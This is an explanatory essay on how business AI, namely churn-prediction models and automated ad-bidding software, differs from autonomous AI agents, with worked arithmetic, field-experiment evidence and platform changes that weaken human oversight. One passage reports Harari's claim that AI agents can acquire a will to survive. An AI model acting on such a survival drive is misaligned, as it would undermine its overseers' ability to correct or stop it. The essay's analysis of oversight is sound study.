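# AI as a marketing and data-analysis tool versus autonomous AI: how the distinction is drawn

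## The contrast and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech, processing language or making decisions. People who discuss its risks often distinguish the AI that firms use today, which predicts what customers will buy, places advertisements and finds patterns in sales data, from autonomous AI, which they usually picture as a future system with broad abilities that pursues goals by itself. They usually conclude that business software can cause problems such as wrong forecasts, leaked data and unfair treatment of some customers, but that only autonomous AI carries a risk of people losing control of it.

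That contrast combines four distinctions: a small range of tasks versus a large one, advice versus action, human checking versus none, and the present versus the future. The last no longer holds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) pointed out that by 2025 AI systems could already shop online and fix software faults, and that companies had released products such as OpenAI's Operator and Cognition's Devin. The other three distinctions can vary independently. For example, software with a single task may act without supervision, while a very versatile model may only give advice.

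### Tool or agent: two positions

In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes three ways of talking about AI: as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She argues that people who describe AI as a competitor credit machines with agency that people lose to whoever designs and controls the machines. Those who describe it as a collaborator, she argues, treat people and machines as the same kind of thing, although collaboration requires parties with comparable powers of intentional action and moral responsibility. She concludes that AI is a tool, which people use to act on the world for their own purposes. Her argument depends on a demanding definition of agency, which requires forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining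 one's own thinking). She holds that current machines have none of these.

She was criticizing a remark by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, who had said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent. He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). A knife is a tool, he said, because its owner decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, and AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. He had made the same distinction in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, where he said that people decide what a printing press prints and where an atom bomb falls, whereas AI begins to take over such decisions. Several of his examples are quite mundane, such as AI that decides who gets a bank loan, a job or a university place.

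Harari and Margaryan could both be right about the loan software. If a bank lets a program approve and refuse applications, the program decides the outcome, which is all that Harari's example requires. The same program has no forethought and cannot examine its own conduct, so by Margaryan's definition it remains a tool. They disagree about stronger claims, such as Harari's statement at Davos, made without citing evidence, that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. But a machine's lack of intentions does not show that a person controls it, since a firm can hand decisions to software that has none. Part of Margaryan's case concerns how people ought to build AI, which is a separate dispute. Neither use of the word "agent" settles whether a person sees a particular system's decisions before they take effect, which is a practical question for anyone assessing that system.

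### What firms report

Survey evidence supports the business half of the contrast. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers that the US Census Bureau collected from employers between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Among those firms, sales and marketing was the most common function (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), and 57% used AI in three functions or fewer. Where employees worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, 85% of firms reported writing or editing and 47% reported document analysis, so a good deal of what firms call using AI is drafting text.

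The same paper reports that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks. In the questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), firms could tick that AI performed a task an employee used to do, supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, introduced a new task, or did none of these. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 51.5% of AI-using firms nationally ticked "none of the above". At most 48.5% could therefore have reported augmentation alone, so the 66% is most likely a share of the firms that reported some effect on tasks. On that reading, roughly 32% of all AI-using firms (66% of 48.5%) use it purely to augment tasks, and about half see no effect on employees' tasks.

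Around 10% of firms responded, some 117,000 businesses, so the estimate's accuracy depends on whether they use AI about as much as the firms that didn't. The Census Bureau weights the answers to match the country's mix of states, sectors and firm sizes, but this cannot correct for differences in enthusiasm for AI between firms of the same size in the same trade. The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a finding that 7% of US firms report using AI when asked about producing goods or services, and 17% when asked about any business function. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

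The U.S. Census Bureau's questions do not measure autonomy. The Bureau counts predictive analytics, data analytics, virtual agents and decision-making systems all as AI, and it does not ask whether the software acts without approval or who reviews its work. A firm whose staff ask a chatbot for slogans and a firm whose software changes prices overnight would both report AI in sales and marketing. The term "augment" does not separate these cases either, because it describes what happens to an employee's work. Software can augment a marketing team that still plans the campaign, and also spend the team's budget unsupervised.

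The survey probably misses some automated systems. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, warned that firms may unknowingly rely on AI inside services they buy from others. This could easily happen with advertising platforms. The survey therefore supports the claim that firms mostly use AI for marketing, strategy and office work, but not the further claim that such AI only advises.

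### The terms

A *narrow system* is built for a single kind of task, such as estimating each customer's chance of buying. A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. It is usually a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The same model can write an advertisement, translate it and summarise customer complaints. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do, and it comes in degrees.

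The difference between a *tool* and an *AI agent* lies in what follows the calculation. A tool calculates the best action and displays it. An agent calculates the best action and executes it. Suppose that an online shop sells a coat for $100 and makes $40 on each sale. Its software estimates that a certain customer has a 10% chance of buying at full price, a 16% chance with $10 off and a 20% chance with $20 off. The expected profit is the chance of a sale multiplied by the margin:

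- full price: 0.10 × $40 = $4.00
- $10 off: 0.16 × $30 = $4.80
- $20 off: 0.20 × $20 = $4.00

Suppose marketing software selects a $10 discount for a customer. A tool shows the discount to a manager, who decides whether to offer it, while an agent emails the offer to the customer itself.

Both cases use the same arithmetic, so they share any mistake in it. Suppose the discount has no effect on whether people buy. The expected profit with $10 off is then $3.00, a dollar less than at full price. A manager who sees the recommendation may remember that last winter's discounts did nothing and turn it down. An agent that sends the offer to 200,000 such customers before anyone arrives at work costs the shop about $200,000. Many agents also repeat the two steps, using the result of one action in the next calculation, so an early error can affect a long series of actions.

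The distinction is less clear when the manager approves every recommendation without reading it. The software still meets the definition of a tool, but in practice the approval is no check on what it does. Writers also use the terms differently. Feng and colleagues call any software an agent if it contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. At the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, the software may suggest actions unprompted but carries them out only after the user approves. For those suggestions, the two-step definition would class it as a tool.

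Feng and colleagues note that earlier writers often used *agency* and *autonomy* interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the actions open to the system. (They count any impetus to act as an "intention" so that the word can apply to software; Margaryan would not accept this.) Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to work without its user's involvement. A program that can only switch off an advertisement once the day's budget runs out, and does so all year unsupervised, has little agency but a lot of autonomy. An assistant with access to the customer database, the mailing list and the company's payment card has far more agency, but very little autonomy if it asks permission before every step.

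*Capability* is what a system can do, and *permission* is what an operator allows it to do in a given deployment. A language model may be able to write and send a newsletter to every customer, but the firm using it may only let it save drafts. The firm can quickly change that setting without changing the model. Testing what the model can do therefore doesn't fully show what it will do in a particular office, and a safety claim based on current permissions holds only while those permissions stay in place.

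*Oversight* is a person's ability to see, check, stop or reverse what a system does. *Companies using AI have nearly doubled—but only to 5.4%, Census Bureau finds* (Schneider, 2024) includes an example from Erik Paul, chief operating officer of a software company in Orlando. Paul used AI to make marketing images and help write compliance paperwork, but said he could never blindly copy and paste the results because the software sometimes added wrong details. He read the output before using it, which works for a page of text but would not work for thousands of advertising bids a minute.

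### Four questions and a grid

These terms lead to four questions that anyone can put to an AI system:

1. How wide is its range of tasks? Developers can test a program that predicts purchases against last year's purchases. They cannot list in advance every request that a general-purpose model will receive.
2. Does it advise or act? The answer depends on the step after the calculation, and one system may advise on some matters and act on others.
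3. Who checks it, and when? A person may approve each action, review a sample afterwards or look only when a customer complains.
4. What can go wrong, and can anyone undo it? A marketing team can correct a poor forecast next week, but it cannot recall an email that 200,000 people have received.

The questions apply to a particular use of AI within an organisation, since no single answer covers a whole firm. Castellacci similarly argues that measuring AI in business should involve classifying each application, meaning a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. One of his examples is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought an assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, and applied it to its own archive of past software migrations. An outsider would learn little about that application from the product's name.

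The answers to the first two questions can vary separately, as a grid of marketing and retail examples shows.

| | A person approves each action | The system acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | A model ranks customers by their chance of leaving, and a manager decides whom to call | Software sets a bid for each advertising slot as the auction takes place |
| General-purpose model | A language model drafts a campaign, and an employee edits and sends it | A language model runs a shop: it orders stock, sets prices and answers customers |

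The usual contrast covers the customer ranking and the shop but leaves out the other two cells. Someone who sorts systems by generality alone will overlook the bidding software, although it spends real money faster than any person can follow. Sorting by autonomy alone puts the bidding software next to the shop, although the shop can make far more kinds of mistake.

Moving across the grid, from approval to action, is much easier than moving down it, from a narrow system to a general one. A firm may only need to remove a confirmation button to move across, but it needs a different model to move down. Feng and colleagues note that a capable agent can consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They allow that capability may still influence autonomy, and it probably does, since a firm has more reason to stop checking a system that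 rarely fails.

The grid is also coarse. It has no cell for a system that carries out a plan on its own once the user has approved it, and it doesn't account for agency. Two bidding programs can fall in the same cell even if one can spend at most $500 a day and the other can spend the whole year's advertising budget.

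## A model that predicts which customers will leave

Subscription businesses lose some customers every month, which marketers call *churn*. Mobile phone companies lose 15 to 30% of their subscribers each year, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Many firms therefore use a model that estimates each customer's chance of leaving, so that a marketer can send some customers an offer before they leave. The model is a narrow system and a tool, since it produces one number per customer and cannot send anything.

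### From past records to a score

The model is trained on records of customers who the firm already knows stayed or left. An analyst might take everyone who had a subscription on 1 January, list what the firm knew about each customer that day, and mark those who had left by 1 April. The records can be quite personal. *Churn Reduction in the Wireless Industry*, by Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues, used data on nearly 47,000 American subscribers, including the location of all their calls.

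Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to turn such records into a prediction. It multiplies each fact about a customer (x) by a weight (b) and adds up the results, together with a fixed starting value (b₀):

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

This sum can be any number, so a second formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a large positive sum gives nearly 100%, and a large negative one gives nearly 0%. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to what really happened. As a result, customers who left tend to get higher scores than those who stayed. The analyst then tests the formula on customers whose records were not used in training.

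Suppose that the starting value is −2.1. Each month since a customer last used the service adds 0.5, each complaint in the past year adds 0.8, and each year as a customer subtracts 0.3. Customer A joined two years ago, last used the service three months ago and has complained twice:

z = −2.1 + (0.5 × 3) + (0.8 × 2) − (0.3 × 2) = 0.4

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

Without the two complaints, her score would be about 23%. Customer B joined a year ago, last used the service two months ago and has never complained, which gives z = −1.4 and a score of 20%.

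The software recalculates every score overnight and stores it in the firm's customer database. In the morning, a marketer opens a list sorted from highest score to lowest, sees customer A at 60%, and decides whether to send her an offer. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) notes that customer-management software uses the same class of model to score possible buyers and choose when to send emails, and that advertising platforms use it to set bids automatically.

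### Why the riskiest customer can be the wrong target

Whether the marketer should start at the top of the list, as its order suggests, depends on how much the offer would change each customer's chance of staying. The score does not measure that. Suppose an offer costs $10 whether or not it works, and a retained customer is worth $200.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of leaving without the offer | 60% | 20% |
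| Risk of leaving with the offer | 58% | 10% |
| Value of the lower risk | 0.02 × $200 = $4 | 0.10 × $200 = $20 |
| Cost of the offer | $10 | $10 |
| Net result | −$6 | +$10 |

Customer A is three times as likely to leave, but she is the worse target. At these prices, an offer pays for itself only if it lowers the risk of leaving by more than five percentage points. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) built a model that ranks customers by the profit an offer would add after its cost. In two field experiments, the model led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

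The logistic regression supplies only the first row of the table. The second row requires an estimate of the offer's effect, which statisticians write as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is what a customer would do if they received the offer, Y(0) is what the same customer would do without it, and E is the average over customers with characteristics x. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but a firm can estimate the average difference by sending the offer to a random selection of customers and comparing them with similar customers who did not get it. Marketers call a model of these differences an *uplift model*.

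### Field experiments on retention offers

In *Retention Futility* (2018), Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School questioned the usual practice of targeting the customers at highest risk of leaving. She ran field experiments with over 14,000 customers at two companies. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message for a random group of members. A wireless company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts. Ascarza then used random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, to estimate how each customer's response depended on their past behaviour and personal details.

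Targeting customers by their expected response to an offer, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. Targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn. Ascarza's article for managers, Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021), gives slightly different figures (5% and 8% for the two companies) and adds that the customers who responded strongly had almost no overlap with those at high risk. At the wireless company, customers' data usage predicted how they responded to the offer. How recently they had engaged with the firm predicted only whether they would leave.

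Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* that Ascarza compared the two targeting rules by simulation. The gains are therefore estimates of what a campaign would have achieved. The companies had sent the offers at random, which makes the estimates more reliable. Among the customers either rule would have picked, some had received the offer and others had not, so she could compare the two groups. But the study covered only two companies and two offers, so another firm shouldn't expect gains of the same size.

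A retention campaign can also cause customers to leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, studied a campaign that encouraged phone customers to switch to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers in the campaign left, compared with 6% of the control group. The experiment covered about 65,000 customers, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers found support for two explanations: the message weakened customers' habit of staying put, and it drew their attention to how they had been using their phones.

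Targeting customers by risk sometimes reduces churn. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a randomised trial at a large telecommunications company, in which listing likely leavers for a phone call lowered churn by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%. At the prices in the table above, however, that reduction is worth only $3.80 per customer, so a $10 call would lose money.

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches comes from student finance. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed a field experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. A random selection of them got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated how much of this gain the university would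 have kept if it had reminded only half of the students:

- A random half would have kept 50% of the gain.
- The half with the highest estimated effects would have kept about 68%.
- The half chosen by the researchers' preferred method, which combined predictions of behaviour with estimates of the effect, would have kept around 75%.

Targeting the students least likely to apply worked very poorly. Athey and colleagues (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2025) found that a simple logistic model explained the pattern well. In this model, a reminder adds the same amount to every student's z. If that amount is 0.4, a student with a 50% chance of applying rises to 60%, while a student with a 5% chance rises only to about 7%. Students in the middle therefore gain most. Other offers may not follow this pattern (customer A is near the middle of the curve but hardly responds), so a firm has to run its own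 experiment.

### Recent evidence on estimating effects

Firms now use estimates of how promotions affect customers in live campaigns. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a model that selects promotions for lapsed users of the delivery platform iFood. In a live test against another allocation method, Segment-EMA, the model increased conversion (the share of users who responded by buying) by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6%. The test didn't directly compare targeting customers by estimated effect with targeting them by their risk of leaving.

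Sapru (2025), in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, compared effect-based and risk-based rules for selecting customers, using an experiment at an unnamed subscription service. The effect-based rule selected 6.47% of customers and the risk-based rule 34.69%. Estimated retention was 95.8% under the effect-based rule and 92.4% under the risk-based rule with one statistical method, but 93.4% and 93.0% with another. The effect-based rule needed fewer messages, but its advantage in retention may have been tiny.

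Estimating effects also requires better data than predicting behaviour. *Stability-Aware Uplift Policy Selection for Customer Retention* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested both approaches on a public dataset of telecommunications customers. Effect-based targeting earned more when the researchers simulated a randomised offer. But conventional prediction earned more when they used existing differences in contract type as a stand-in for an offer, because customers on different contracts also differ in other ways. The effect-based model that earned the most also often picked quite different customers each time the researchers retrained it.

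Estimates for single customers are especially unreliable. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) classed 98% of individual estimates in a large marketing dataset as uncertain. Ranking customers was still useful for selecting groups. In a simulated campaign, contacting the top 20% of customers was 3.9 times as efficient as contacting people at random. A marketer can reasonably use such a model to choose 10,000 recipients, but has little reason to trust its estimate for any one of them.

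A firm that has never tried an offer has no responses to learn from. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) argues that an ordinary prediction of who will leave can still help rank customers, provided that those more likely to leave also respond more strongly to the offer. The experiments above suggest that the firm should test this assumption as soon as it has sent the first offers.

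### What a person at the screen can miss

A marketer who reads the list can catch obvious errors, such as an offer to someone who has already closed their account. The loss on customer A is much harder to catch. The marketer could phone her, confirm the prediction that she is thinking of leaving, and still approve an offer that loses $6 on average. To discover the loss, the firm would have to withhold the offer from a random group of high-risk customers and compare them with those who received it.

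Faults in the records also carry over into the scores. If a competitor halves its prices in May, a model trained on the first three months of the year will underestimate how many customers are about to leave. If the firm has long served some districts badly, more people there will have left, and a model that uses postcodes will give higher scores to everyone in those districts. If the firm then offers discounts to customers with high scores, similar customers elsewhere will pay more for the same service. In *Effective Customer Management*, a set of slides for marketers, Ascarza (2022) said that targeting is often unfair and asked what it would cost firms to be fair. A marketer can't easily judge whether targeting is fair from a list that shows only names and percentages.

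Human approval protects privacy even less, because the intrusion happens when the firm collects the data. Call locations can reveal where a subscriber lives and works. A thief who copies the database gets that information even if the marketer rejects every recommendation.

People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment did not involve customer scores, so it does not show how many bad recommendations marketers approve. But correcting a retention list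 often takes extra effort too, because approving the list takes one click, while overruling a score means opening the customer's file.

Giving marketers more time may not stop them from relying too much on the model, because the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites some research in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and other research in which they relied on it less. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For a retention list, this could mean showing how many of last quarter's customers with a score near 60% left, and whether the offer made a difference to them.

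### The four questions

The model's range of tasks is about as narrow as it could be, whether or not the law counts such a simple formula as AI. It estimates how likely each of one firm's customers is to leave within a given period, and it cannot write a retention offer or answer a complaint.

A model that predicts which customers will leave is an advisory tool if it only shows its scores to a marketer. If a programmer made every score above 50% trigger an email, the same model would be part of a system that acts without approval.

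The marketer checks the model's recommendations before a campaign, and an analyst can check the results afterwards. The analyst's check matters more for the choice of target, because only a comparison with customers who got no offer can show whether the money was well spent.

Most of the likely harms are small and easy to stop. The firm would lose $60,000 by sending the offer to 10,000 customers like A, but it could drop the campaign the next day. Unfair treatment may last much longer, because customers who miss out rarely know what the firm offered others. Some customers who leave because of a campaign will not come back, and nobody can undo the theft of call records.

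## Automated advertising: narrow systems that act on their own

Online advertising platforms rely on the same kind of prediction as the churn model, but their software spends money based on the prediction without showing it to anyone first. When somebody opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, must pick one of tens of millions of ads almost instantly, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*. Its systems score more than a billion ads per second. Because a person could not keep up, advertisers set a goal and some limits in advance, and the software makes the individual decisions.

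### One auction, step by step

Suppose an online shop sells a lamp for $50 and wants at least $4 in sales for every dollar it spends on advertising. Someone types "reading lamp" into a search engine, which auctions the ad space beside the results while the page loads.

The shop uses *auction-time bidding*, in which software calculates a new bid for every auction. The software starts by collecting signals about the search. Google's version, Smart Bidding, uses more than 20 of them, including the device, the location, the time of day and the words of the search, as Rijo notes. A model then turns the signals into the chance that a click would lead to a purchase. If that chance is 2%, a click brings in $1 of sales on average (2% of $50), and the shop can afford to spend a quarter of that:

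highest bid = (chance of purchase × value of the sale) / target = (0.02 × $50) / 4 = $0.25

If someone's signals look more like those of past buyers, the model might predict a 5% chance, and the highest bid rises to $0.625. So two people who search for the same words a second apart can attract very different bids.

Next, the search engine compares the shop's ad with rival ads. Search engines generally charge only when somebody clicks, so they multiply each bid by the chance of a click. If the lamp ad has a 4% chance of a click, a bid of $0.25 is worth 1 cent per showing. A rival that bids $0.40 for an ad with a 2% chance of a click offers 0.8 cents per showing and loses. Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won, which here is $0.20 per click (0.8 cents divided by 4%). If 2% of clicks lead to a sale, as predicted, the shop gets $5 in sales per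 dollar spent on the ad, which is more than it asked for.

The result of the click then updates the model. In a logistic regression like the one for churn, a common method changes each weight in proportion to (y − p)x, where x is the signal, p is the predicted chance of a purchase, and y is 1 if the person bought the lamp and 0 if not. At p = 0.02, y − p is −0.02 for a click without a sale and 0.98 for a click with one, so a sale moves the weights 49 times as far.

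Because sales are rare, the software needs many clicks before it has much data to learn from. Microsoft's working minimum for this kind of bidding is 30 conversions (sales or other results the advertiser wants) in 30 days, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If each click has a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, 30 sales take about 1,500 clicks, and the number of sales from that many clicks will often be five or six higher or lower by chance.

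Nobody at the shop sees these steps, so a mistake in the setup can cost money for weeks. Suppose the shop's website reports every sale twice. The model learns to predict a 4% chance of a sale when the true chance is 2%, and the highest bid doubles to $0.50. If the shop pays that price, it gets $2 in sales per dollar spent on ads, but its reports show the $4 it asked for.

### How the software tests new ads

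The software also has to choose between ads for the same product, and a new ad has no results yet. A *bandit algorithm* tries each ad and shows the better performers more often, without waiting for a separate test to finish. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines likewise has to spend coins to find out which pays best.

In a common version called Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible click rates for each ad. For every visitor, it draws a rate at random from each range and shows the ad with the higher draw. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the software shows the better ad more often. Each ad's share of the traffic therefore equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

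Suppose the software starts with no information about two lamp ads, shows each to 100 people, and then updates its estimates after every batch of visitors.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 views | 100 views, 2 clicks | 100 views, 5 clicks |
| Probability of being the better ad | 14% | 86% |
| Next 1,000 views | 140 views, 3 clicks | 860 views, 43 clicks |
| Updated probability | 2.5% | 97.5% |

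Ad A would appear about 25 times in the next 1,000 views. The two ads have drawn 53 clicks so far, about ten more than an even split would have produced at the same click rates.

This efficiency makes some errors slow to correct, because an ad that starts badly through bad luck then gets little traffic. The algorithm also maximises whatever measure the advertiser chose. If ad B exaggerates how bright the lamp is, it may get more clicks but also lead to more returns, which are not in the algorithm's data.

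Meta's engineers face the same problem with new ads. Matt Steiner, a Meta vice-president, told AdExchanger that the company has started using language models to describe each ad by attributes such as brand, colour and style. The ranking software can then start from data on similar products. Meta still has to test a new ad on people, he said, but for less time. Meta's software still only chooses ads, so a language model can work inside a narrow system without making it general.

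### What people still control

An advertiser on Google's platform chooses a bidding strategy and sets a budget and usually a target. PPC Land reports that on 17 August 2026 Google began holding some campaigns more closely to those targets. If a shop with a tight budget set a target of $4 in sales per dollar of advertising and had been getting $6, the software now steers it back toward $4. A cautious target used to do no harm, but the shop now has to set its target at the return it wants.

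According to Rijo, Google's software also writes ad text from the advertiser's web pages, refreshes it at least every 48 hours, and shows the new version only if it predicts that version will outperform the advertiser's own text. The check on the automated text is therefore also automated. Google is much stricter about account access. It now requires a second administrator to approve some sensitive account changes, but it doesn't require anyone to approve bids.

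To run an automated campaign on Meta, an advertiser needs to supply only an objective, a budget, a country and some images or text. People can still review the ads through a built-in approval flow in the tools Meta announced in June 2026, IT Brief UK reported. From 30 October 2026, Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads, as Rijo reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026).

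That gives advertisers a good reason to check everything, but many will not have time. In Expansión's *De Google a los agentes de IA* (2026), a Meta representative described a shop with 10,000 products that needs different images, texts and videos for different audiences. If each product had five versions and each version took a minute to review, checking them all would take more than 800 hours.

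Microsoft has gone further and withdrawn a control. A maximum cost per click, or Max CPC, limits what the software may bid for one click. Microsoft announced that from 1 October 2026 advertisers would no longer be able to set one on new campaigns that aim automatically for the most clicks, the most conversions or the highest total value of conversions. PPC Land lists several exceptions:

- campaigns that already existed on that date
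- portfolio strategies, under which several campaigns share a goal and the software can move money between them
- Target Impression Share, a strategy that bids for placement instead of sales
- enhanced CPC, under which the advertiser sets a base bid and the software adjusts it
- campaigns that advertisers create through Microsoft's programming interface, until 12 January 2027.

Microsoft says that a cap can stop its software from meeting the advertiser's goals even when the cap is above the average cost of a click, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Ads Is Removing Max CPC From New Campaigns*. For the lamp shop, a $0.40 cap doesn't affect the usual $0.25 bid, but it prevents the full $0.625 bid for the visitor with a 5% chance of buying, whom the shop most wants to reach.

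The same cap protects the shop when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts 5% and the true chance is 1%. Ten thousand clicks at $0.625 would cost $6,250 and bring in about $5,000 in sales. With the cap, they would cost at most $4,000. Microsoft also earns more when clicks cost more, so it has a financial interest in the change in addition to its stated reason.

Max CPC was never an absolute limit. Microsoft's Navah Hopkins explained, in a post covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising* (2025), that other settings could raise a $1 bid to $1.44, equivalent to two 20% increases. But the advertiser had chosen those settings too, and could work out the highest possible price in advance. A target applies to an average, so the advertiser can't use it to work out the highest price of a single click.

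OpenAI is making a similar change to the ads it sells in ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Updates With Intelligent Bidding, New Cost Targets* reports that maximum bids on existing campaigns will end on 1 January 2027 and that advertisers will set a target cost instead. OpenAI warns that actual costs may be higher or lower than the target.

Microsoft lets advertisers set some hard limits, mostly on where their ads appear. They can block up to 5,000 search terms per list in its automated Performance Max campaigns, according to Microsoft Advertising (2026). An optional set of features called AI Max enters auctions for searches the advertiser never listed and rewrites the ad to match them. Advertisers can ban only 25 exact terms from that text, though they can add 40 guidelines on tone and phrasing. The report on these extra searches covers only those that led to a click,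 according to PPC Land, so advertisers cannot see which searches showed their ad without getting one.

AI Max also works only with conversion-based bidding, and the two main strategies of that kind are among those losing the cap. The campaigns with the most freedom to enter new auctions will therefore often have no fixed limit on the price of a click. An advertiser can still cut the budget or stop the campaign, but only after noticing a problem. The advertiser can't approve each bid because the auction would end first, which is a small example of the general argument that competition favours agents.

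### How far Meta has got with full automation

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to automate advertising completely. A brand would supply a picture of the product and a budget goal, and AI would make the whole ad and decide who should see it, according to the passage Social Media Today quoted. Madhyamam Online's *Meta eyes fully automated AI advertising by 2026, pushing industry disruption* puts the deadline at the end of 2026. Even under this plan, the system would only make suggestions about the budget.

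By the third quarter of 2025, Meta offered end-to-end automated set-up for campaigns that seek sales, app downloads or enquiries from possible customers, PPC Land reported. According to Marketing Dive, Meta's end-to-end AI advertising tools were earning over $60 billion a year at that point. The growth figures in AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* imply that Meta's apps earned about $51 billion that quarter, so these tools probably accounted for almost 30% of revenue. These figures do not measure how many of those advertisers reviewed the ads before they ran.

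Meta has since automated more of the work. In June 2026 it announced a tool for creating ads from start to finish (PPC Land, 2026). In October it said that its business assistant, which had mainly given advice, would also be able to generate parts of an ad, update its targeting and change its budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). If the assistant can change a budget without the advertiser's confirmation, it acts as an agent for that decision, a degree of autonomy that the Wall Street Journal did not describe.

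Other Meta products still leave the last step to a person. Muse for Small Business, launched in autumn 2026, drafts campaigns. In November, Meta told Expansión that businesses that followed its assistant's recommendations got 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion. However, businesses that take the advice may differ from those that ignore it in ways that also affect sales. On this evidence, advertisers can hand over nearly everything, but full automation is still one option among several. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described a future in which advertisers provide only their objectives and payment details.

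### Skewed delivery

A narrow system can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues (2019) studied how Facebook delivers ads after an advertiser has chosen an audience. They found that some groups were less likely than others to see particular ads, even when the advertiser had set very inclusive targeting. The ad's content and budget both contributed significantly to the skew.

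An ad's content can skew who sees it. Suppose an employer bids $0.50 per click for a job ad open to everyone. The platform predicts that men will click 3% of the time and women 2%, so the ad is worth 1.5 cents per showing to a man and 1 cent per showing to a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.2 cents in both cases, this difference of one percentage point means that the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. In practice, rival bids vary between auctions, so the skew would be partial.

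The budget matters because showing ads to some people costs more. If the platform predicted the same 2.5% click rate for everyone, the job ad would be worth 1.25 cents per showing. Suppose shops compete hard for women's attention, so rival ads are worth 1.6 cents when shown to women and 1.1 cents when shown to men. The job ad would again reach only men, even though the employer didn't distinguish between the sexes and the platform predicted the same click rate for both. An employer with more money could raise the bid to $0.70 and reach both.

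The software may then perpetuate the skew because it learns mostly from the people who see an ad. If few women see it, the platform collects little evidence that they would have clicked. An employer who checks the ad's wording and audience settings will find nothing wrong, because the skew arises during delivery.

The study is several years old, and Meta has since rebuilt much of its ranking system. The results are good evidence that ad delivery can discriminate without being instructed to, but an employer cannot use them to estimate how skewed a campaign would be today. Meta's newer method of describing ads by their attributes could reduce this skew or worsen it. The method improves the software's initial prediction of who will like a new ad, but if past job ads reached mostly men, that prediction may send the next one to men from the start.

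### Language models that buy advertising

The bidding software described above works inside a single platform. Since 2025, advertising companies have also been building agents based on language models, which can plan a campaign and buy ad space from several sellers. A marketer might ask for 500 lamp sales in Texas for under $10,000, and the agent would look for suitable websites, check what space they have and order it.

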